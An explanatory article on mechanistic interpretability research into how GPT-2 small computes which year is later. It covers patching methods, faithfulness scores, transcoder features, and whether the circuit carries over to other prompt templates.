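# Greater-than and arithmetic circuits tested beyond their original templates

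## What does it take to test a circuit beyond the prompts it was found on?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain those predictions in terms of the computation inside the network, often by looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers have traced circuits for choosing a year later than a given one and for simple arithmetic, nearly always using prompts built from a template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots for a few words or numbers. A circuit that explains the model's behaviour on thousands of such prompts may still fail to explain it when the wording is different, the numbers are larger or the operation changes. The findings concern answers that open, mostly small models give in one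 step, and they do not measure what the strongest current systems can do.

### From a prompt to a prediction

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible completion.

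The model takes in text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of them. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the prompt can stop after "17" and leave one token to predict. Each token starts as a vector of several hundred numbers, and a stack of layers then refines the vector at each position. The successive states at one position form the residual stream, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the model's running state for that token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) that read the running state and add something to it. Because these components only add to the state, the final state is the sum of the original vector and every component's contribution.

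Attention heads carry information from one position to another. In the year prompt, the model makes its prediction at the final "17", a few tokens after the "32", so some head has to copy the start year to that last position. An MLP works within a single position. Each of its neurons, of which GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer, fires more or less strongly depending on the running state, then adds a fixed vector scaled by how strongly it fired.

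After the last layer the model turns the final state into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities. To score the year prompt, Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all valid end years and subtract the total for the invalid ones:

probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > 32 − Σ p(y) over y ≤ 32

A model that puts 0.85 on the years 33 to 99, 0.05 on 00 to 32 and the rest on other tokens scores 0.80.

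### Reading the running state and changing it

The simplest way to look inside the model is the logit lens. The researcher takes the running state at a middle layer, or the output of a single component, and converts it into logits, as the model normally does only at the end. If a head has copied the start year to the last position, its output should score high on "32". Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token at a middle layer, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The lens gives hints about what information is present, but researchers have to intervene on the model's internal state to learn what it uses.

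Activation patching does this with two prompts and three runs. The first run uses a counterfactual prompt, which is the year prompt with 1701 in place of 1732, and saves the activations, the values each component outputs. The second runs the 1732 prompt normally. The third runs the 1732 prompt again but replaces one component's activation, such as the output of MLP 10, with its saved value. If the model now assigns more probability to the years between 02 and 32, MLP 10 was carrying information about the start year. If nothing changes, either MLP 10 was not carrying that information or another component made up for the loss.

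Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the direction of the swap matters. Putting counterfactual values into a normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while putting normal values into a counterfactual run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If two heads can each supply the start year, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either would help.

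Patching MLP 10 also changes the input to MLP 11, which influences the answer too. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen connection. To isolate MLP 10's direct effect, one can send the 1701 version of its output straight to the logits while MLP 11 still receives the 1732 version. The technique first appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes through a network.

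### How much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for

To check a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. That is, they remove the other components' contributions by setting them to zero, to their average over the dataset, or to their values on a counterfactual prompt. Zero is the crudest choice. A component may never output zero in normal operation, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, pass on the warning that zeroing can break a model even where the component is unimportant. What survives the ablation gives the faithfulness score, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write as:

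F = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0))

Here m is the performance score, M the full model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and 0 the model with everything ablated, which serves as the baseline. Suppose m is the logit of a right answer minus that of a wrong one, and that the full model scores 4.0, the baseline 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Then F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the full model's gain over the baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that F can exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model, or fall below 0 if it does worse than the baseline. F also depends on the ablation method, a weakness that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) discusses.

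When average values are used for ablation, the baseline model loses what is particular to each prompt but keeps what all the prompts share. Marks and colleagues describe it as a model that has information about the task but not about the specific input. In the year example, it would still have information that the sentence concerns a span of time and that a two-digit number comes next. Components that detect the kind of sentence can therefore be left out of the circuit and still contribute to the test result. Nobody has checked whether they would also contribute when the sentence is changed.

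### Why researchers use templates, and what a template leaves untested

Patching compares two runs position by position, so the tokens of the two prompts have to line up. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing the key tokens with similar ones of equal length. The altered prompt is still an ordinary prompt, whereas the earlier method of adding random noise to the token vectors seems to push the model into states it does not normally enter. Templates make it easy to generate thousands of such pairs and to require single-token answers, so that one probability distribution covers the whole answer.

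GPT-2's tokenizer encodes 1700 as one token, so "17" followed by "00" never appears as two tokens in normal text. Hanna and colleagues excluded such years, which narrowed the data to start years ending in 02 to 98, in the centuries that begin with 11 to 17.

A more basic limit is that patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a sentence names a political leader and asks for the country. If the two prompts differ only in whether they name Angela Merkel or Joe Biden, patching finds components that deal with the person. It misses any that establish that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need those equally. In the year-span template, the features both prompts share include the verb "lasted", the order of the two years, the use of digits, the two-digit range and the fact that a larger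 number is always right. A mechanism that raised the probability of every number above the last one mentioned, whatever the sentence asked, would therefore pass a test on this template.

For this reason, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour. They write that an explanation that is accurate on one dataset may carry over to another, but in general does not.

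### Three claims that "the circuit generalizes" can make

In the year circuit, a few heads pass on the start year and late MLPs raise the probability of the years after it. One way to test the circuit beyond its original prompts is to try it on a prompt about a price that ranges from $1732 to another number starting with 17.

**The answer carries over to new prompts.** The model still gives most of its probability to numbers above 32. This is the easiest claim to check, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

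A circuit's components carry over if the same heads and MLPs still perform the task on new prompts. One test runs the old circuit on the new prompts, with everything else ablated, and computes its faithfulness, F. Another searches for a fresh circuit on the new prompts and measures the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components (or connections) the two circuits share divided by the number in either. The two tests can give different results. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the country of a capital with its circuit for naming the category of a thing, and found a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit reached 0.2 on the category task.

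**The function carries over** if the components still compute the same thing from the same information. Finding which components matter does not establish this, because a head that copies the start year in one sentence might copy something else in another. A direct test is to move activations between templates. For example, one could take the start-year signal from a year prompt with 1760 and insert it into the price prompt with 1732. If the function is the same, the cutoff should jump from 32 to 60. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports such a test for subject-verb agreement. Activations from the other templates worked when inserted into the simplest template, but activations from the simplest template did not work in the others.

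Circuits with different components can also perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, using rare tokens for some and common ones for others. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated extractions on the same kind of token. Yet in all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

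Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that different templates for the same task, including greater-than, activate different circuits in two small models. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They conclude that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task. However, their evidence is largely about how much the circuits overlap, and some rewordings have a smaller effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of the same data did.

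Rai and colleagues measured faithfulness across 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Five of the pairs involved addition, all in one 8-billion-parameter model. Three of these transferred both ways and two only one way. Transfer usually worked in only one direction, so whether a circuit transfers often depends on which wording the researcher started from.

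### Right or wrong answer, same or different circuit

On a new prompt, a model can answer correctly or incorrectly, and in either case it may or may not use the original circuit. Hanna and colleagues found all four outcomes in GPT-2 small.

| | The year circuit does the work | Other components do some or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | A rising list of years that breaks off after "1732, 17" |
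| **Wrong answer** | "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | "1732 is smaller than 17" |

The rising list is a mild case because GPT-2 used the whole year circuit plus one more MLP and two more heads. An accuracy test would still count it as a success. When "ended" and "started" are swapped, the correct answer is an earlier year, but the same circuit becomes active and favors later ones. A test that checked only which components were active would record perfect transfer. A faithfulness score might too, because F compares the circuit with the full model, which is also wrong. On "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeats 32 using other heads and MLPs. The circuit could have produced a valid answer, so this failure is about when the circuit becomes active and reveals little about what it can compute.

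### Lookup table, heuristic, algorithm

Even when the same circuit gives the right answer, that doesn't show what kind of procedure it carries out. The year-span template has only 97 possible start years. A model could store the valid end years for each of them and behave exactly like one that compares numbers, and Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit might work this way. The two explanations make different predictions only for inputs outside the tested range.

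A lookup table stores a separate answer for each input. For an input with no entry, we would expect a guess or the answer from a neighbouring entry.

A heuristic is a rule that relies on one feature of the input and gives the right answer only some of the time. "The number with the larger tens digit is larger" works for most pairs of two-digit numbers. Outside that range it works inconsistently and makes systematic errors, such as ranking 145 above 932 because 4 is more than 3. Many heuristics together can cover a range almost completely. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes that models do arithmetic this way, with a "bag of heuristics" made up of neurons that each favour certain results, such as those between 4 and 6.

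An algorithm is a single procedure that applies to every valid input, such as comparing two numbers of equal length digit by digit from the left. A model that uses this procedure should answer correctly on numbers of untested lengths, until it runs out of layers or precision.

These predictions are hard to test cleanly. A longer number may split into tokens differently, so a model with a sound comparison procedure could fail because the digits never reach that procedure in usable form. Success on longer numbers might also come from a different circuit. A test outside the original range therefore has to track the circuit's components as well as the model's answers.

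## How does GPT-2 small pick a later year?

Hanna and colleagues filled the noun slot in the year-span template with 120 nouns for things that can last a while, such as "siege", "dynasty", "voyage", "coma" and "unemployment". They used FrameNet, a database of English word meanings, to collect the nouns.

The prompts exclude years that GPT-2 encodes as single tokens. They also exclude the lowest and highest remaining years of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right answer and one wrong answer.

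### How well the model does on its home template

Alongside the probability difference, the researchers use a second measure. With YY as the start year and p(y) as the probability of the two-digit year y, it is:

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect probability difference of 1 without using the start year. But its cutoff sharpness would be 0 on nearly every prompt, because it would give no probability to the years on either side of the start year.

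On 10,000 random prompts, GPT-2's probability difference averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Its cutoff sharpness averaged 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The model spreads most of its probability over roughly the first 15 to 20 years after the start year. Dividing 80% to 90% among that many years gives each one 4% to 6%, so the jump in probability at the start year is about as large as the probability of each of those years.

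The model's most likely year was valid on every prompt, and 98.6% of its top five years were valid. When the researchers also removed the final "17", so that the model had to supply the century too, it still put at least 89% of its probability on valid continuations.

Hanna and colleagues suggest that the drop after 15 to 20 years reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages last in GPT-2's training text. The drop is unrelated to comparing numbers, so even on the original template, the model's answer combines a comparison with an estimate of duration.

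### Working backwards from the answer

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and any of these 156 components might help pick the year. (Layer numbers start at 0, and head 9.1 is head 1 of layer 9.) Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the ones that do. They paired each prompt with a copy in which the start year is 01, which is lower than every start year in the data. A component that receives the copy's input and otherwise works as usual will therefore raise the scores of nearly all two-digit years, including the invalid ones, and the resulting error is easy to measure.

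The heads that copy the start year attend to it rather weakly when it is 01, so the swap changes how strongly they copy as well as what they copy.

The researchers first looked for components that affect the logits directly. Using 490 prompts, about five for each start year, they replaced one component's direct contribution to the logits with its 01 version, left all other paths unchanged, and recorded the change in probability difference. They tested only the last position, because components at earlier positions cannot directly affect the next-token logits. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects.

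MLPs 8 to 11 cannot read the start year from earlier in the sentence themselves, so the researchers looked for the components that feed them. They started with MLP 11 because it is closest to the output. Patching every earlier component along the route through MLP 11 showed that it depends mostly on the other three MLPs. MLP 10 reaches the output both directly and through MLP 11, so the researchers patched both routes together and found that MLPs 8 and 9 mattered most to it. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and head 9.1, and MLP 8 depends on six heads in layers 5 to 8 (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11).

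The resulting circuit has seven heads and four MLPs, 11 of the model's 156 components. Many of the heads also have a weak direct effect on the logits, and the circuit includes those connections.

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Hanna and colleagues ran the model on 01 input everywhere except along the circuit's connections. This is a demanding test because even the four MLPs receive 01-run values from everything outside the circuit. The probability difference was 72.7%. They report this as 89.5% of the original 81.7%, although the ratio is closer to 89.0%. The cutoff was slightly sharper than in the intact model, at 8%.

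The opposite test gave the circuit 01 input and the rest of the model normal input. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, well below what a model with no preference would score. The circuit was presumably still working, and so favoured the years soon after 01, which are too early on most prompts. The other 145 components, which processed the real start year, could not make up for this.

The researchers also tested other circuits of similar size in similar parts of the model. Circuits that shared no heads or no MLPs with the original did very badly. Once a circuit had at least one complete path from the start year through a head and an MLP to the logits, each additional component it shared with the original improved its score, and shared MLPs improved it most.

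### Where the heads get the start year

A head computes a query at the position that receives information and a key at each position that might supply it. The match between query and key sets how much attention each position gets, and the value is the content the head then moves. Patching the queries and keys of the circuit's heads with 01 input reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, while patching the values disrupted it entirely.

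Hanna and colleagues traced the values back to the start of the network. At the start year's position, the values come mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. MLP 0 depends mostly on the token itself. With these parts added and 01 input everywhere else, the circuit reached a probability difference of 71.5%, which is 98.3% of the shorter circuit's score, and a cutoff sharpness of 10.5%.

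The researchers excluded the heads' queries from this test, so the queries received normal input from the whole model. The extended circuit therefore explains what the heads copy and which parts of the model prepare it, but it doesn't fully explain how the heads find the start year in the sentence. That step is arguably the most likely to change when the wording changes.

### How the heads and MLPs divide the work

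At the last position, the circuit's heads attend to the start year. Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs and found that the start year was the most strongly favoured token in GPT-2's whole vocabulary. The start year is not a valid answer, since the end year has to be later, but it is the information the MLPs need.

The researchers then drew the same kind of picture for each MLP, a grid with a row for each start year and a column for each end year. An ideal comparison would fill the triangle where the end year is greater than the start year. They also measured how much performance fell when 01 input reached an MLP's direct route to the logits, and when it reached the route through later MLPs.

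| MLP | Pattern in its output | Drop from patching the direct route | Drop from patching the route through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A diagonal along the start year, no triangle | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises the years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Raises the years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | Its only route | No later MLP |

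MLP 8 works mainly by influencing the other MLPs, and its output does not look like a comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 do most of the comparing. MLP 11 also contributes, but with an upper limit, which Hanna and colleagues interpret as a maximum duration for the event. A cap of 50 years makes sense for a war or a siege but would be strange in a general mechanism for comparing numbers, so at least one of the circuit's largest parts appears adapted to sentences about time.

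### An ordered set of years that may not matter

If GPT-2 compares years as quantities, it might represent them in order, and the MLPs could use that order. To look for such an order, Hanna and colleagues recorded the running state entering each MLP on a prompt for each of the 97 start years. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these states vary most. Plotted on those two directions, the start years lie in order along a curve, increasing clockwise.

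The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, shows the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is outside it, shows none. The stored vectors for the two-digit tokens are already in order before the model does any processing, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads would only have to join that cluster to the rest and move the result to the end of the sentence.

Earlier work cited by Hanna and colleagues gave some reason to think the order matters. A small transformer trained on modular addition developed orderly number representations only when it stopped overfitting and began to generalize. If GPT-2's circuit were a lookup table, it would need to distinguish 97 start years but not to arrange them in any particular order.

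The causal tests gave little support to this idea. Ablating the directions found by principal component analysis barely changed the model's performance. The researchers then erased the start year from the heads' output with LEACE, a method that edits vectors so that no weighted sum of their entries can recover a chosen piece of information. If the MLPs depended on a linear scale of years, performance should have collapsed, but the probability difference fell by about a fifth, from 81.7% to 64.7%.

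Some information about the start year evidently survived the erasure. Neurons respond nonlinearly, so they can use information that no weighted sum would reveal. If LEACE treated the year as a single quantity, markers for particular years might also have remained. Erasing the order did some harm, so the tests don't show that it is useless. But they make it hard to infer a general sense of number size from the neat curve, and Hanna and colleagues conclude only that the ordered information may not fully explain the behaviour.

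### Why no single neuron can compare two years

Hanna and colleagues studied the comparison more closely in MLP 10, which has the largest direct effect of the MLPs they examined. They patched the direct contribution of each of its 3,072 neurons in turn. Patching most of them made almost no difference, so a fairly small group of neurons accounts for most of MLP 10's direct effect.

No member of that group can do the comparison alone, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Because a neuron can only scale its fixed vector, its contribution to the logit of end year y, when the start year is s, is a product of two numbers:

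contribution(s, y) = a(s) × d(y)

Here a(s) is how strongly the neuron fires for start year s, and d(y) is how much its fixed vector favours end year y. Suppose d(y) is positive above 50 and negative below. This helps when the start year is 50. When the start year is 30, the neuron pushes down the valid years from 31 to 49, and when it is 70, the neuron pushes up the invalid years from 51 to 70. Firing more strongly scales the pattern but leaves the cutoff at 50, whereas a comparison needs a cutoff that moves with s.

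Several neurons together can move the cutoff. For example, nine neurons could have thresholds at 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Each fires when the start year is at or above its threshold, and then adds one unit to every year above that threshold. For a start year of 65, the first six fire. Years above 60 receive six units, years from 51 to 60 receive five, and earlier years receive fewer. The total therefore favours years from 61 onwards, which is wrong only for 61 to 65. More neurons with closer thresholds would reduce the errors.

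Pairs of start and end years can be laid out in a table, with a 1 for each valid pair and a 0 for each invalid one. The table has 97 rows, and none of them is a combination of the others, so reproducing it exactly takes a sum of at least 97 such products, though a rough version takes far fewer.

The actual neurons in MLP 10 are less tidy than these nine. The fourth most important one favours later years whatever the start year is. The tenth pushes down every end year, but only when the start year is among the last ten or so, where few valid answers remain. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. Together, the top 10 neurons roughly compute greater-than. The sum of the top 100 or 200 rises consistently between each start year and the year after it. Hanna and colleagues observed that neurons in the other MLPs split the computation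 in the same way.

The logit lens could distort these pictures because it skips the rescaling that GPT-2 applies to its running state just before computing the logits. The researchers checked this by patching the top neurons' direct routes and measuring the actual change in the logits. The patterns differed only in size. Patching the top 10 neurons together gave the same result as adding up their separate effects.

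So MLP 10 compares years by adding many partial preferences. This could be a lookup table with blurred entries or a collection of threshold rules. A later study of arithmetic found a similar division of work among neurons. The neuron pictures don't show whether each part covers a wide or narrow range of years, since a single neuron may combine several unrelated functions.

### Replacing the neurons with sparse features

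Neurons often fire for many unrelated things, which makes them awkward to interpret one at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tried to get around this with a transcoder, a much wider substitute network trained to give the same output as an MLP while using few of its units at once. Its units are called features. Each one has an encoder vector that determines how strongly it fires and a decoder vector that it adds to the output:

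z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ |z_i(x)|

The first part of the training loss penalizes any difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's. The second penalizes total activation, which pushes the transcoder to use only a few features for each input. For GPT-2 small, the transcoder has 32 features for every dimension of the running state, or 24,576 per layer, compared with 3,072 neurons in the MLP it imitates.

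A transcoder also lets researchers answer some questions from the weights alone. An early feature's effect on a later one equals the early feature's activation on the prompt times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for every prompt, so without choosing any prompts, the researchers could ask which tokens would tend to activate a given MLP 10 feature.

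Dunefsky and colleagues first traced one year prompt and found that features in MLP 10 mattered a great deal and that head 9.1 supplied their input, which agrees with the original circuit. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the MLP 10 features whose activation varied most. They traced the connections from these features back through head 9.1 to the first layer and found two-digit numbers among the tokens that would most strongly activate them. This held for the connections computed from weights alone, which they had not fully expected, since only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

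Each of the three features that varied most responds to a certain range of start years, boosting later years and suppressing earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues take a small set of such features as a simple, approximate account of MLP 10.

They also tested whether features describe the computation more compactly than neurons. They ranked the 100 features and the 100 neurons that varied most, kept the top k of each, set everything else in the layer to zero and measured the probability difference. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better, and a handful recovered most of the full model's performance. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score. That feature raises all end years about equally, and removing it prevented the drop. Even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original model.

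This comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons. It ranks them by their variation across prompts, which is a reasonable sign that a neuron responds to the start year, but Hanna and colleagues ranked them by how much patching them changed the answer, and the two rankings may differ. The scores also aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Dunefsky and colleagues compute probabilities among the two-digit tokens only. On other tasks, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which learn a related kind of feature. They needed only about 100 neurons for a circuit on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. The advantage of learned features may therefore be smaller than it looked in 2024.

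### Features that work only near 1711

In June 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a later re-analysis that found much narrower parts using cross-layer transcoders. Like an ordinary transcoder, a cross-layer transcoder takes input at one layer, but each of its features can also add to the output of every later MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced the method together with attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the answer for a given prompt.

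Goodfire trained such a substitute for all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features per layer. It then built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely next tokens. It ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and recorded which end years each selected feature promoted or suppressed.

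Goodfire chose the clearest or most interesting features by hand for its write-up. Some of them hardly look like parts of a comparison:

| Feature | Start years for which it has an effect | Effect on end years | Where it fires most strongly in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Raises about 10 to 30, lowers later years | Before the larger numbers in a sequence |
| 349410 | 11 only | Raises years around 11 | Before numbers under 30, as in timestamps and dates |
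| 425104 | Largely independent of start year | Raises years after 12, especially after 60 | On later years in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | Largely independent of start year | Raises years after about 15, lowers earlier ones | Before the largest number in a sequence, including prices and percentages |
| 402486 | Under 27 | Raises low years, lowers higher ones | Before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Raises even years, lowers odd ones | Before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" |
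| 475549 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Raises years ending in 2 | Before the number 2 |

Another feature favours multiples of 5 and disfavours years that end in 1, 4, 6 or 9. Round numbers are common in text, so this could help GPT-2 predict the next token, but it doesn't help it decide whether one year is later than another. Feature 402486 works against the right answer for most of its range but ranked 14th of 137 by influence. The parity feature ranked sixth of 146 for the answer "20".

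Feature 349410 comes closest to an entry in a lookup table, a comparison Goodfire also makes. Feature 461858 would be one of many local rules, each covering a few start years. Goodfire suggests that other prompts would reveal similar features for other ranges. This is a reasonable guess, but Goodfire didn't test a second prompt to look for them.

Dunefsky and colleagues found features with broad ranges, while Goodfire found a mixture of very narrow and almost constant ones. Part of this difference probably comes from how they selected features. Goodfire's prompt starts from 1711, so every selected feature is active when the start year is 11. That includes features that respond only to 11 and features that respond to nearly everything, but excludes those that respond only to, say, 60 to 80. Dunefsky and colleagues selected for variation across 100 start years, which excludes any feature with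 a constant response. Goodfire acknowledges that combining scores from many prompts might remove some distracting features and produce a cleaner circuit, closer to the original one.

The training objective may also favour narrow features. In the imagined set of nine threshold neurons, six had to fire for a start year of 65. Training penalises a transcoder for that much activation. With tens of thousands of features available in each layer, the transcoder can lower the penalty by assigning one feature to a small group of years, even if the model itself uses several broad ones. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues make a similar argument in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), a joint review whose contributors include Hanna. They think the narrowness likely results from how sparse transcoders are trained. In their experience, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in the underlying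 model, leaving lookup-like features where the model has a continuous arrangement of numbers.

They add that an attribution graph records how the model handled one input. It can show how GPT-2 gets from 1711 to a later year, but finding a general procedure, if there is one, would require comparing many such graphs.

Goodfire's two ways of describing a feature also sometimes disagree. Feature 349410 has an effect on the year prompts only when the start year is 11, but its examples from ordinary text involve many different numbers. Feature 425104 appears to track which year is larger in ordinary text, but its effect on the year prompts barely depends on the start year. Goodfire doesn't know why, but suspects that looking at each feature's effect in isolation misses how features interact. It also notes that the measure was designed for ordinary transformers, where a neuron writes one vector,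 rather than for features that write several.

The narrowest features are therefore weak evidence about GPT-2 itself. The neurons are better evidence that the model combines parts that each work for a limited range of years, because they belong to the model and were not shaped by a sparsity penalty. One of the three most important neurons in MLP 10 is inactive for start years from about 10 to 50, and another of the top ten matters only near the end of the century. Those ranges are much wider than a single year, but none of these neurons does the comparison by itself, and Hanna and colleagues identified all of them with prompts in which something lasted from one year to another.

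## Does the year circuit work on other prompts?

Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on eight other kinds of prompt. For those where the model seemed to use the year circuit, they repeated their sufficiency test, in which everything outside the circuit runs on a prompt with 01 as the start number. The score is the share of the model's probability difference that remains. YY again stands for a two-digit number.

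| Prompt | Right answer | What GPT-2 favours | Components at work | Performance recovered by the year circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Above YY | Above YY | Year circuit | 98.8% |
| "The price of that necklace ranges from $17YY to $17" | Above YY | Above YY | Year circuit | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Above YY | Above YY | Year circuit, MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 | 67.8%, or 90.3% with the three additions |
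| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | Below YY | Numbers on both sides of YY | Others | No figure |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | 05 | Often 04 | Others | No figure |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Above YY | YY itself | Others | No figure |
| "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Below YY | Above YY | Year circuit | Over 90% |
| "lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Below YY | Above YY, less clearly | Year circuit | Over 90% |

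Some of the published figures disagree. The paper's appendix puts the price prompt above 90%, but the main text gives 88.9%. The appendix also gives GPT-2 a probability difference of only 75% on the price prompt, against 90% on the others. The 75% may be left over from the first version of the paper, which has the same sentence about a different prompt, in which something happened in 17YY and it is now "some years later". The first version reported 52.7% and 82.8% for the rising list, which has the lowest recovery in both versions.

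### Right answers from the same circuit

The prompt with "started" and "ended" lightly rewords the original template. It still describes an event in time and puts the earlier year first, so the 98.8% mainly shows that the circuit doesn't depend on the verb "lasted".

The price prompt is more informative because it has nothing to do with time. Hanna and colleagues tested it with 20 goods, including necklaces, paintings, fridges and plants, and most of the start number's effect still passed through the year circuit. This is their best evidence that GPT-2 reuses one mechanism in different contexts.

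The sufficiency test is weaker evidence about how GPT-2 recognizes that a larger number should come next. The rest of the model still receives the prompt about a price range during the test, so components outside the circuit could be responsible for that recognition.

The rising list contains no words, and the original circuit recovered only about two thirds of the performance on it. Path patching showed that MLP 8 also took input from MLP 7, which depended on heads 6.1 and 7.11. The late MLPs kept their role but received input from more components. The circuit's boundary is slightly unclear, since a poster by Hanna and colleagues already lists head 6.1 as part of the ordinary year circuit.

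Hanna and colleagues also tried random sequences. When these were short, GPT-2 still favoured larger numbers. Some of its success on the rising list may therefore come from a default bias towards larger numbers, which would produce valid answers even if the model had not detected the trend. Context can weaken this bias, since after five falling numbers GPT-2 favoured neither larger nor smaller numbers.

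### Prompts on which GPT-2 uses other components

The exact-step list rises by two each time, but GPT-2 often adds one instead. Hanna and colleagues varied the step along with the last number to avoid the single-token year 1700, but the step was always greater than one. On these lists, the model seems to count up by one and ignore the step size.

GPT-2 fails on the prompt "1732 is smaller than 17" but succeeds on sentences that only imply a comparison. This is the most surprising failure, because a general greater-than operation ought to be available when a sentence states the comparison outright.

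Hanna and colleagues report that the model relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs for all three failed prompts. This claim is harder to check than the others because their appendix gives only the predicted probabilities for these prompts, while it includes path-patching results for the successes and the wrongly triggered cases. They also advise researchers in the appendix to choose tasks the model can solve, because otherwise there may be no circuit to find.

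### Wrong answers from the same circuit

Years BC count down, so a war that began in 732 BC ended in a year with a smaller number, but GPT-2 predicts a larger one. It makes the same mistake when the prompt gives the year an event ended and the model has to fill in the year it began. In both cases the path-patching results look like those for the original template, and the circuit recovers over 90% of the model's mistaken behaviour.

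Hanna and colleagues also found more direct evidence that the circuit causes these errors. Disrupting the circuit's components improved the model's performance when they scored it against the right answers.

Their poster lists both prompts among the behaviours the circuit supports, alongside the price range and the rising list. That makes sense if "supports" means the circuit produces a greater-than response. But two of the four answers are wrong, so it would be a mistake to count all four prompts as evidence of mathematical ability.

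In most of the table, when a text gives a span between two numbers or an increasing list, GPT-2 raises the probability of numbers greater than the last one it read. The words "ended", "started" and "BC" should reverse the direction, but they don't. So the circuit seems to produce the same response each time and to have no mechanism for "less than".

Hanna and colleagues suggest that this reflects GPT-2's size and training data. Greater-than patterns are common in text, and a small model may lack the capacity to learn rarer ones such as less-than. In *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers*, Lan and Barez (2023) searched for a less-than prompt that GPT-2 small could complete. They found none, even when they added worked examples and imitated common patterns in text.

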